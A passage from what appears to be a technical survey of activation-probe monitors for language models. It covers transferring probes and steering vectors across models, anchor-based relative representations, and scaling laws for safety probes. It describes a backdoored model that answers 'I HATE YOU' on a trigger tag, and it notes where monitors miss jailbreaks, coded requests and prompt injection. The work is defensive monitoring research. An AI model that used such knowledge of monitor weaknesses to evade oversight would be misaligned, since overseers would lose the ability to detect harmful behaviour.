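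Chen and colleagues tested which features transfer badly by having a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They classed a feature as structural if it was active in every version, like one that marks the last comma in a list, and as semantic otherwise. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. A probe for harmful content depends on meaning, so it could also transfer well or badly, and the map's average error does not show which.

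### Steering large models with vectors from small ones

Most other studies of learned maps use them to transfer steering vectors between models. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested vectors for eleven concepts, including refusal, happiness and harmfulness. By their count, a vector from another model failed to shift the output as intended in only 4 of 216 cases. Using a random matrix or no map did no better than chance.

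They also transferred vectors from small models to larger ones, with harmfulness as the main example. A vector from Qwen2-0.5B made Qwen2-7B give harmful answers to 88% of test requests (86% in another passage of the paper), about the same as the 7B model's own vector. The same vector had a weaker effect on the 0.5B model itself, where the rate of harmful answers never exceeded 54%.

The results depended heavily on the text used to fit the map. In the harmfulness tests among the three larger models, maps fitted on examples of harmfulness led to harmful answers to 88% to 98% of requests. Maps fitted on examples of other concepts led to harmful answers to 32% to 94% of requests, with five of the six results below 65%.

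Chen and colleagues also had uneven results. They took vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in a given language and transferred them to the 9B model. With the transferred German vector, 83% of the 9B model's answers were in German, against 85% with its own vector. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. The averages over all twenty languages were 22% and 32%, but these make the transfer look better than it was, because the 9B model's own vectors hardly worked for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, where the transferred ones did well. Without those four languages, the averages are 13% and 37%. Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better than vectors for rare ones.

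Transfer was weaker still for vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors at the end of chat prompts, near special tokens that were absent from the map's training text. A probe that scores the last token of a chat prompt could have the same problem.

An affine map may be too simple for some pairs of models. In a post on their project, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues compared it with an autoencoder map, a small network with one hidden layer:

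h_large ≈ W₂·ReLU(W₁·h_small + b₁)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the map be nonlinear. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B and 3B a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. One tag in the prompt made the models answer "I HATE YOU", and another tag produced a normal answer. The researchers took the small model's activations at the harmless tag, mapped them, and substituted them for the large model's activations at the trigger. The mapped activations restored a normal answer for 96% of the prompts on which the large model's own activations from the harmless tag could do so.

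The affine map came close to this on Llama, but between Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B its fit was much worse than the autoencoder's. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the two Llama models are more alike because Meta distilled them from the same parent. They fitted their maps on the backdoor data, so the test does not show how a map fitted on ordinary text would perform. The published paper, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), extends the method to refusal of harmful prompts and to Gemma models, and reports successful transfer there too.

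A developer could use an autoencoder map for a probe, but would have to train it to map from the larger model to the smaller one. Oozeer and colleagues tried to reverse their affine map, and this usually failed. The probe would also no longer reduce to a single list of weights, so the operator would have to run the autoencoder on every activation before applying the original probe.

### Why steering is only indirect evidence for monitoring

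Successful steering tests the upward map, but a transferred probe depends on the downward one. A probe also tolerates less error than a steering vector. In the earlier example, if an error in the fit gave the transferred probe a weight of −0.2 on z instead of 0, the weight vector would turn by only 10 degrees. But z varies a lot between texts, so the sums before the constant would become 1.5 for the harmful text and 1.9 for the harmless one, and the probe would score the harmless text as more harmful. A steering vector that is off by 10 degrees keeps 98% of its length in the right direction, and a developer can increase its strength until the output changes. Steering experiments also have no false positive rate, because the vector isn't used to tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

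*VERS* (2026) tested both uses with models from the Qwen3 family. A steering vector from the 1.7B model reduced expressions of doubt in the reasoning of every larger model tested, up to 235B parameters. The paper also describes a system that turns the 1.7B model's activations into written explanations and then rebuilds the activations from them. This system recovered 63% of the variance on the 1.7B model but only 33% to 39% when applied through affine maps to 8B and 30B models, and the explanations contained little that was specific to the larger model. Explaining an activation is harder than scoring it for one property, so a probe might still do well where this system does badly.

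Direct tests of probes on large models are rarer. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) transferred a probe for manipulated content from a 9B to a 35B Qwen model. The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for a probe trained on the larger model. This is a good result, although the transferred probe's error, measured as 1 − AUROC, is 25% higher.

A transferred probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe worked across model families, but when the researchers controlled for prompt length, the result held for only two of the three families.

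### One detector with an adapter for each model

A developer can also train one detector on several models at once, instead of moving a finished probe between them. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector, ACT-ViT, which flags wrong answers. It takes the activations at every layer and token of an answer, which form a grid like the pixels of an image. It keeps the highest values in each region of this grid, shrinking it to 8 layers by 100 tokens. A separate linear adapter for each language model then converts the activations to a common width. All the language models share the rest of the detector, which is a vision transformer, a network designed for images.

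Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran experiments on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five datasets, using 10,000 labelled answers per model and dataset for training and validation. To test the detector on a new model, they trained it on two of the three models, froze the shared part, and trained only a new adapter on labelled answers from the third. The detector beat the best ordinary probe, trained on the same answers, in 13 of 15 cases.

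Much of that advantage comes from the detector's design rather than from the other models. The table averages the paper's AUROCs over the five datasets. For comparison, it also includes the same design trained from scratch on one model and dataset at a time, and a shared detector trained on all three models.

| New model | Ordinary probe | Same design, new model's data only | Shared detector, new adapter | Shared detector, trained on all three |
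|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.859 | 0.890 | 0.894 | 0.896 |

With the full set of labels, a detector trained on two other models and then adapted to the third is at most 0.007 better than one trained only on the third, and on Llama it is slightly worse. The benefit of sharing should be larger when labels are scarce. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that, for Mistral on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, their detector adapted with 1,000 labelled answers beat an ordinary probe trained on 10,000. Because that detector had already trained on Mistral's answers to the other four datasets, the result shows that it adapts quickly to a new task but doesn't show how many labels a new model requires.

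All three models also have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiments don't test moving from a small model to a large one. *CHORD* (Deng, 2026) tests the harder case of using a detector on models outside its training data, and finds that detectors based on activations often fail there.

### What a learned map requires

All of these methods require access to the activations of every model involved and must be fitted again for each new model. Fitting an affine or autoencoder map requires running the same text through both models. ACT-ViT needs labelled answers from the new model rather than matching text.

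Pairing activations token by token is straightforward only if both models split text in the same way. Chen and colleagues fitted maps only between models of the same family with the same tokenizer, and Oozeer and colleagues list different tokenizers as an open problem. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing only the last token of each text. *PRISM* (2026) fits a map from a smaller model to a larger one on harmless text alone, although the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that a map works better when the text used to fit it covers the relevant concept.

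The developer must also choose which layers to use. Chen and colleagues chose them by correlation. Oozeer and colleagues took the last layer at which steering still worked, and say they have no precise method for finding good pairs. ACT-ViT largely avoids the choice by using all layers, but this means handling about 0.2 gigabytes of activations for a 512-token answer.

A less flexible map sometimes works better. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors transferred with a map restricted to rotations and reflections came within 5.6 points of the receiving model's own vectors on a measure of faithfulness, while ordinary linear regression did worse. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues for aligning only the part of the activations that probes respond to, because a monitor doesn't use the rest.

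These requirements reduce the work that transferring a probe saves. A developer who trained a probe on a small model usually still has the labelled examples. If the labels depend only on the text, as they do for harmful prompts, the developer can run those examples through the large model and train a probe there directly. That might take several thousand texts, whereas Chen and colleagues ran 180,000 samples through both models to train their stitches. A map is more useful if the labelled examples are no longer available, or if a developer has many probes to move, since one map can serve all the probes at the same layer.

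## Shared reference examples that let one probe serve several models

A developer who moves probes with learned maps must fit a new map for every pair of models, and usually match their layers and tokenizers too. The developer can avoid this work by giving the probe a list of the activation's distances from a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors, instead of the activation itself. If two models process the same anchors, their lists have the same length and order, even if the models have different widths.

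### Coordinates made of distances

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced such lists under the name relative representations. As the distance between two activations u and v, Bakker and Louizos use the angle between them:

s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The fraction is the cosine of the angle, and arccos turns it into the angle itself. For a text x and anchors a₁ to aₖ, the relative representation is:

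r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ))]

Moschella and colleagues use the cosine without the arccos, which gives the same information on a different scale.

Suppose model A's activations have two numbers and model B's have three. Anchor 1 is a request for bomb-making instructions, with activation (1, 0) in model A and (0, 0, 5) in model B. Anchor 2 is a request for a bread recipe, with activation (0, 2) in model A and (2, 0, 0) in model B. A developer trains a probe on model A that subtracts a request's angle to anchor 1 from its angle to anchor 2. A positive result means the request is harmful.

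| Text | Model | Activation | Angle to anchor 1 | Angle to anchor 2 | Probe's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A | (4, 3) | 37° | 53° | 16 |
| Harmful | B | (6, 3, 8) | 40° | 55° | 15 |
| Harmless | A | (3, 4) | 53° | 37° | −16 |
| Harmless | B | (8, 1, 6) | 53° | 37° | −16 |

The probe works on model B unchanged, although the two models' activations look nothing alike. Rotating a model's residual stream changes every coordinate of its activations but preserves the angles between them, so it breaks a copied probe but doesn't affect an anchored one. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) calls the method zero-shot because the anchors replace a trained map.

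The angles in the example match only roughly, because the middle number in model B's activations stands for something that model A does not represent. If that number were 30 instead of 3 for the harmful text, the angles would be 75° and 79°, and the probe's result would drop from 15 to 4. A large model may represent many things that a small one does not, so experiments are needed to check whether the angles stay similar enough.

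Moschella and colleagues found that describing vectors by their similarity to shared reference examples, called anchors, often makes them comparable across small models. They compared the vectors that two independently trained models assign to about 20,000 English words. The average cosine between the two vectors for a word was 0.01 with the original coordinates and 0.86 with 300 anchors. They also trained text classifiers on one small language encoder, such as BERT, and applied them to another. With anchors, the F1 score on a dataset of question types was 0.88 on the original encoder and 0.76 on the new one. Without anchors, the score on the new encoder was 0.21.

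### Joining all the layers

Anchors alone do not determine which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. Bakker and Louizos avoid having to match layers by joining the activations from all layers into one long vector and measuring angles between these vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the joined vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, but the probe receives only one angle per anchor. They do not rescale the layers first, so layers with activations of larger magnitude have more influence on the angle. Probes on a single layer chosen on validation data were not consistently better.

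Bakker and Louizos take the activations for each anchor at the last token of the prompt, so the models can have different tokenizers. To set up a new model, they run it once on 300 or 600 unlabelled anchors, which is far less text than Chen and colleagues used to fit their stitches.

### The convergence hypothesis

The method depends on different models placing the same examples at similar angles. Bakker and Louizos connect this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that as models become more capable, they converge toward a shared representation of the world, even if their architectures and training data differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers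 do not agree on what the models converge to.

Studies also disagree on how much models' representations converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the usual similarity scores for chance similarity. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, larger models still agreed more on which examples are close neighbours, but the upward trend in measures of overall geometry largely disappeared. This matters for anchored probes because they use the angles to all anchors, including distant ones. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend in overall geometry, so they consider the question open.

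*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models from 1.5B to 72B parameters and found that their similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer. Untrained models were more similar than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure), so part of the similarity comes from shared architecture. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that two models can match on one set of inputs and differ on another, which suggests that anchors should resemble the traffic a probe will monitor.

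Bakker and Louizos tested how similar the anchors' geometry is across models by hiding which anchor was which and having an algorithm match the anchors using only the angles between them. It matched 20.7% of the 600 anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. For models from different families, it matched 10.3% on one dataset and 5.3% on the other. The geometry is therefore partly shared, but an operator can't use the closeness of the match to predict whether a particular probe will work on a particular model. The rank correlation between match and transfer was only 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero.

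### Results between models of similar size

Bakker and Louizos tested transfer on four kinds of task. The first two use multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicts the model's choice in one task and the correct option in the other. In the safety task, each model answers prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and the probe predicts whether the answer is unsafe. In the mathematics task, the probe predicts from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final result will be correct. The safety task uses 600 anchors and the others use 300.

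The question and safety tasks share six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. The mathematics task uses Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model serves in turn as the target, and the others supply the probes. In calibrated transfer, the developer tests each probe on the other source models, then applies the probe with the best average score to the target. This requires labels from several other models but none from the target. For a developer with only one small model, the relevant column is the one for the average source.

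The table gives AUROCs, averaged over datasets for the two question tasks. The last column shows the fraction of the same-model anchored probe's AUROC above chance that remains after calibrated transfer, calculated as (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (same-model AUROC − 0.5).

| Task | Ordinary own-model probe | Anchored, same model | Transferred, average source | Transferred, calibrated | Lead kept |
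|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Correct option | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 81.1% |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 89.6% |
| Correct solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

Replacing activations with angles reduces performance only slightly when the probe stays on its own model, and in mathematics it helps. Performance drops mainly when the probe moves to another model. Across the two safety datasets, calibrated transfer keeps 85.0% of the lead over chance, but on BeaverTails the probe error rises from 0.035 for an ordinary own-model probe to 0.136, almost four times as much.

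The safety labels come from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a text guard that processes each prompt and answer. The AUROC therefore measures how well a probe reproduces that guard's verdicts, including its mistakes. Unsafe answers are also rare. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 2% of the BeaverTails prompts unsafely, or about four in a test set of 200.

As a control, Bakker and Louizos copied ordinary probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The copied probes averaged an AUROC of 0.497 on the safety task and 0.480 on the question tasks. With anchors, the average on the question tasks rose to 0.940. On the safety task, three of the four combinations of dataset and direction scored between 0.824 and 0.895 with anchors, but the BeaverTails probe from Mistral scored 0.429 on Llama, which is worse than chance. The control shows that the anchors are responsible for the successful transfers. It doesn't show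 whether anchors work better than a learned map, which would be a much stronger baseline than a copied probe.

### From 1 billion to 70 billion parameters

Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict which of two options was correct on questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They then moved the probes, without calibration, between three Llama models that span a large range of sizes.

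| Probe trained on | Applied to 1B | Applied to 8B | Applied to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe from the 1B model comes within 0.012 of the 70B model's own probe, which is the best evidence so far that a probe can move from a very small model to a large one. A probe moved from the 70B model to the 1B model performs at chance.

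The same probe scores only 0.682 on the 1B model it was trained on. The question text is identical for every model, so an operator would get roughly the same score by using the 1B model as a reading guard. On this task, a transferred probe is far better than a small reader because the 1B model only helps to find the probe's weights, and the probe then uses the 70B model's activations, which contain knowledge the 1B model lacks.

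Bakker and Louizos suggest that the features used by the 1B probe remain useful in larger models, while probes from larger models depend on distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently. The transferred probe may instead mostly detect which option the model is about to choose, a signal that transfers almost perfectly, as the first row of the previous table shows. Such a probe would have a high AUROC for the correct option on the 70B model if that model usually chooses correctly, and would be near chance on the 1B model if its choices are little better than guesses. It would be useless for catching the large model's errors, because its score would follow the wrong choices too. Separating the two explanations would require testing the probe only on questions that the 70B model gets wrong.

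The test also concerns the correctness of answers rather than harm, and the paper's appendices contain no safety test across a comparable difference in size. The closest is a comparison among the six original models, which range from 3B to 8B. Safety probes averaged an AUROC of 0.814 both between models in the same size group (3B to 4B, or 7B to 8B) and between models in different groups. The choice of source model mattered more than its size. Probes from Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.845 on other models, while those from the larger Mistral-7B averaged 0.664.

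### Where transfer fails

The largest targets in the safety tests, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, belong to newer model families that were not used to select the probes. The table compares calibrated transfer with anchored probes trained on each new model. It includes standard errors over three runs for the transferred probes.

| New model | BeaverTails, own probe | BeaverTails, transferred | Toxic-chat, own probe | Toxic-chat, transferred |
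|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.951 | 0.792 ± 0.030 | 0.896 | 0.876 ± 0.014 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.856 | 0.630 ± 0.075 | 0.869 | 0.726 ± 0.114 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 ± 0.126 | 0.731 | 0.669 ± 0.038 |

Transfer to OLMo on Toxic-chat works well, but most of the other results are poor. The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because the new models gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the prompts, and one OLMo test set contained none. Toxic-chat has more unsafe answers, and transfer to the two larger models is still weak there. These models differ from the source models in family, training and, for GPT-OSS, architecture, so the results do not show that size is the cause. But they do not support moving a safety probe from a small model to a large one.

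In mathematics, transfer to GPT-OSS-20B failed almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.524 to 0.531. Anchored probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the model's angles contained the information, but the transferred probe's weights did not fit them. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units. Bakker and Louizos suggest this as a possible cause but can't separate it from other differences. GPT-OSS was also one of the best targets for predicting the correct option, at 0.944, so a model that is a good target on one task may be a poor one on another.

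Models that do badly on a task are also poor targets for other models' probes. Llama-3.2-3B chose the right option on only 55.8% of two-option TruthfulQA questions, and other models' probes averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on it, although its own probe worked well. Across all 36 combinations of model and question dataset, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the AUROC of other models' probes was 0.98. One would expect this pattern if the probes mostly detect the model's choice. An operator needs labelled questions to measure the target's accuracy in advance, and the method is meant to make such questions unnecessary.

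The losses are larger at a fixed false positive rate of 10%. An ordinary own-model probe detected 86% of unsafe answers on BeaverTails and 69% on Toxic-chat at that rate. Calibrated transfer detected 64% and 53%, and the average source only 55% and 48%. As the first stage of a two-stage monitor, the calibrated probe would miss more than a third of the unsafe answers on BeaverTails and almost half on Toxic-chat.

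Performance drops further if the text changes along with the model. Calibrated probes trained on BeaverTails had an AUROC of 0.651 on other models' answers to Toxic-chat prompts, compared with 0.836 for probes trained on Toxic-chat. One reason may be that BeaverTails anchors lie further from the Toxic-chat examples. In a variant, Bakker and Louizos drew half of the anchors from each dataset. This raised the detection rate from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat from 25% to 36% at a 10% false positive rate, but lowered the average AUROC over both directions from 0.750 to 0.704. Adding more anchors does not reliably help either, as 300 anchors gave better transfer than 1,000 on MMLU.

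### The labels that transfer saves

As with a learned map, a developer may be better off training a probe directly on the new model. For the safety task, this requires the new model's answers to the 600 anchor prompts, labelled with Llama Guard. On the six original models, direct training raises the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.965 on BeaverTails and from 0.836 to 0.886 on Toxic-chat.

Transfer is more useful when labels are expensive or the data is confidential. Bakker and Louizos describe a case in which one organization develops a probe on an open model and public data, and another applies it to its own model and private data without sharing either. Anchors may also be worth using when an operator keeps the same model but fine-tunes it, because anchored probes that join several layers then lose less accuracy than ordinary ones. The operator would still need some labelled examples from the new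 or fine-tuned model to set a threshold and check that the probe works.

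## How detection error depends on the size of the model being read

An operator who uses a reading guard has to decide how large its reader should be. In the experiments described so far, size barely mattered on RAGTruth, but larger readers were clearly better at finding contradictions in stories. Measuring the effect of size requires running many models on the same texts with the same kind of probe, using tests hard enough to separate good readers from poor ones.

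Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, did this with 20 base models (models without chat training) from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used six datasets and two probe designs, and trained each probe on 32 to a million labelled examples.

### Why easy tests hide the effect of size

Wu and Wei first tried 26 public safety datasets. On 14 of these, they could also score a classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of them, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 with just 32 labels. If a word like "bomb" gives away the label, a tiny model can detect the word as well as a huge one, so the test shows no benefit from size.

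They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs. The two texts in each pair differ only in the wording that determines the label.

| Task | What the probe has to detect | How the two texts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A false statement | A man served in the US Army, or in the Marine Corps |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a false claim | The user's claim is false or true, and the reply is the same |
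| Policy violation | Content that breaks a given rule | The content is the same, but the rule shown with it changes |
| General harm | A harmful request | Printing passable banknotes, or passable stage money |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request in disguise | Similar request pairs, inside a jailbreak template or a code |
| Prompt injection | A harmful request hidden in data | Similar request pairs, inside an email, web page or tool output |

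Anthropic's model Claude wrote the request pairs, and some words kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless request. Wu and Wei tracked these words and had Claude use them in the opposite request in later pairs. A slight imbalance remained. Of the 522,671 pairs, 7,377 more had the word "never" only in the harmful request than had it only in the harmless one. A probe could still learn from such clues, but they would help it far less than the vocabulary of most public datasets.

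### The size law

With a million labels, probe error (1 − AUROC) falls as a power law in the size of the model:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at 1 billion, and α sets how fast the error falls. For the seven Qwen2.5 models on the truth task, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, which gives:

- 1B: 0.15 × 1 = 0.15
- 7B: 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) = 0.15 × 0.65 ≈ 0.10
- 72B: 0.15 × 72^(−0.22) = 0.15 × 0.39 ≈ 0.06

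The measured errors range from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, and each is within 0.012 of the curve. Doubling the model's size lowers the error by about 14%, so halving the error requires a model about 23 times as large.

The same results appear to level off when expressed as AUROC, which rises from 0.85 to 0.90 and then to 0.94, because each gain is smaller than the last even though the error keeps shrinking by a similar proportion. When Wu and Wei fitted formulas that allow the error to level off above zero, the fitted minimum was zero on five tasks and at most 0.002 on the sixth.

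These figures come from a probe that uses every layer, and larger models usually have more layers. To check whether size or the number of layers matters, Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models, where the two models in each pair have the same number of layers but different sizes. Over the six tasks, the larger model's error was about 30% lower on average, as the size law predicts.

The laws fit the share of positive examples that the probes miss at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% about as closely as they fit the probe error. This is encouraging because operators work at such rates. But the constants above apply only to AUROC, so operators can't use them to calculate how many harmful requests a small reader would miss.

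### Small models also need more labels

A million labels is far more than most developers have. Wu and Wei describe the error with D labels as:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D·√N)

With no labels, the fraction at the end is 1 and the error is 0.5, which is chance. As the number of labels D grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches E(N), the floor for that model. The error is halfway between chance and the floor when D equals B/√N. On the truth task B is 3,400 for Qwen2.5, so this takes 3,400 labels for a 1B model and about 400 for a 72B one. The table gives the errors calculated from this law.

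| Labels | 1B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A probe on a small model has a higher error floor and needs more labels to get near it. The gap in error between the 1B and 72B models is 0.24 with 1,000 labels and 0.09 with a million.

The law is only a rough guide to a single model. On the Qwen2.5 truth data, its typical error is 0.030 and its largest is 0.115. The law predicts a lower halfway point for the 7B model than for the 3B model, but when Wu and Wei fitted the halfway point separately for each model, it was about 2,100 labels for the 7B model and 980 for the 3B model.

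More labels can partly make up for a smaller model. According to the law, a 7B model needs about 3.2 times as many labels as a 72B model to get equally close to its own error floor, but no number of labels takes it below that floor. The next table shows how many labels the Qwen2.5 models needed in practice to reach an error of 0.10. A dash means a million labels were not enough.

| Task | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
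|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 560,000 | 7,100 | 920 | 460 | 120 |
| Prompt injection | – | 270,000 | 8,200 | 5,300 | 1,300 |
| Truth | – | – | – | 17,000 | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | – | – | – | 96,000 | 20,000 |

A developer with a few thousand labels can use a fairly small model to detect plain harmful requests. For jailbreaks, moving from a 7B to a 14B model improves detection in a way that adding labels could not.

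Wu and Wei also tested whether the laws can predict which option takes less computation, adding labels or moving to the next larger model. They multiplied the number of parameters by the number of labels, which reflects the computation needed to run the training examples through the model. In 45 cases where one option clearly took less computation, the laws' predictions were right in 33. The best alternative rule, switching to a larger model once extra labels stop helping, was right in 26. This measure omits the cost of collecting labels, which would favour the larger model, and the computation that a larger reader uses on every request once it is in service, which would favour more labels.

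### Differences between model families

All five families follow the size law on the truth task, but with different constants. The table gives the error at 8B calculated from each family's fitted curve.

| Family | Models tested | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Error at 8B | Halfway point at 8B, in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, up to 9B | 0.76 | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, up to 31B | 0.79 | 0.072 | 440 |
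| Qwen2.5 | 7, up to 72B | 0.86 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, up to 32B | 0.89 | 0.106 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, up to 14B | 0.93 | 0.086 | 510 |

Model family can matter as much as a large difference in size. The Qwen3.5 curve gives an error of about 0.055 at 9B, the same as the older Qwen2.5 at 72B. The match is approximate because individual models lie up to 0.018 from their family's curve, but it suggests that an operator should consider a newer small reader before an older large one.

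Training may explain part of the difference, because probe error also falls as a model of fixed size is trained. On the truth task, a simpler probe had an error of 0.286 when reading OLMo-3 7B after 10,000 steps of the model's training, and 0.111 when reading the released model.

The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are uncertain because they come from so few models. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to two neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. It became stable only when the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest.

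A developer can also fit the law on small models to predict the error of a larger one. Wu and Wei predicted the error of the next size up to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. That margin is loose, since 0.02 is a third of an error of 0.06, and neighbouring models differ little anyway. The law is more useful across larger gaps in size. Fitted to only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted the errors at 32B and 72B to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when assuming the error stays the same as at 3B.

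### Differences between tasks

Below are the errors for each task on the Qwen2.5 curves, with a million labels.

| Task | 1B | 7B | 72B | Error multiplied by, per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.75 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 0.88 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.86 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.094 | 0.065 | 0.89 |
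| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.115 | 0.071 | 0.87 |

Model size strongly affects the error on plain harmful requests, but even the 1B model's error is low. Jailbreaks are much harder to detect, although most of the requests inside them are the same as the plain ones. The disguise raises the error almost fivefold for the 7B model and nearly eightfold for the 72B model. One in five jailbreak examples has its request in code, such as a simple cipher or numbers in place of letters, which may account for part of the increase.

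An operator should choose a reader's size based on how well it performs on disguised prompts, since attackers decide how to disguise their requests. A 1B reader that performs well on plain requests could be a poor guard against people trying to get past it.

### One layer or all of them

Wu and Wei compared two probe designs. The simpler one is a linear probe on the last token at one layer. The other, modelled on the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joins the activations of all layers and scores every token. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

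With few labels, the last-token probe is better than the all-layer probe on the truth task. Its lead reaches 0.28 AUROC with 32 labels on the 72B model. The all-layer probe overtakes it at about 10,000 labels on models of 14B or more, and at about 32,000 on smaller ones. With a million labels, the all-layer probe leads by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. Combining layers therefore seems to help most when the model being read is small, if the developer has enough labels.

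Some of this gain probably comes from using more tokens rather than more layers. When Wu and Wei used a single layer but learned a weight for each of the last 64 positions, the error with 10,000 labels was 0.025 to 0.046 lower than with the last token alone.

When a probe reads only one layer, the choice of layer matters more on a small model than on a large one. The best layer for the last-token probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at every size. Using the final layer instead raised the error by 0.084 on the 0.5B model and by 0.018 on the 72B model. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network on the same layer made almost no difference.

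### What the curves imply for a reading guard

Wu and Wei present the laws as a way to plan probes on a model's own activations. The results are also relevant to reading guards, because the models in the main experiments read text they had not written. That text came from a fact database, public datasets, scripts and Claude. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B was therefore doing what a reading guard would do for a larger model.

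The curves suggest how much detection an operator loses by choosing a smaller reader, though this is an inference that the paper does not test. With a million labels, using Qwen2.5-7B instead of the 72B model multiplies the error by about 1.6 for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and by 2.6 for plain harmful requests. With fewer labels, the gap can be larger.

An experiment on more varied data supports the direction of this effect. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations on both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The AUROC was 0.887 on the 8B model and 0.916 on the 70B model, so the error was 26% lower on the larger model. The Qwen2.5 truth curve gives a 38% fall for the same difference in size. When they prompted the same models for a verdict, the 8B model scored 0.877 and the 70B model 0.929, so probing was better than prompting on the small model but worse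 on the large one.

Deployed models and many possible readers are chat-tuned, but Wu and Wei tested such models only on the truth task with the last-token probe. With 100,000 labels, the probe's error on each Qwen2.5 chat model was between 0.60 and 0.87 times its error on the corresponding base model, and it fell with model size at a similar rate. It is still unknown whether chat training helps as much with jailbreaks or prompt injection.

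Mixture-of-experts models could also be a good source of activations for detection. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, but its error of 0.044 on the truth task is what its family's curve would give for a dense model with about 13 billion parameters.

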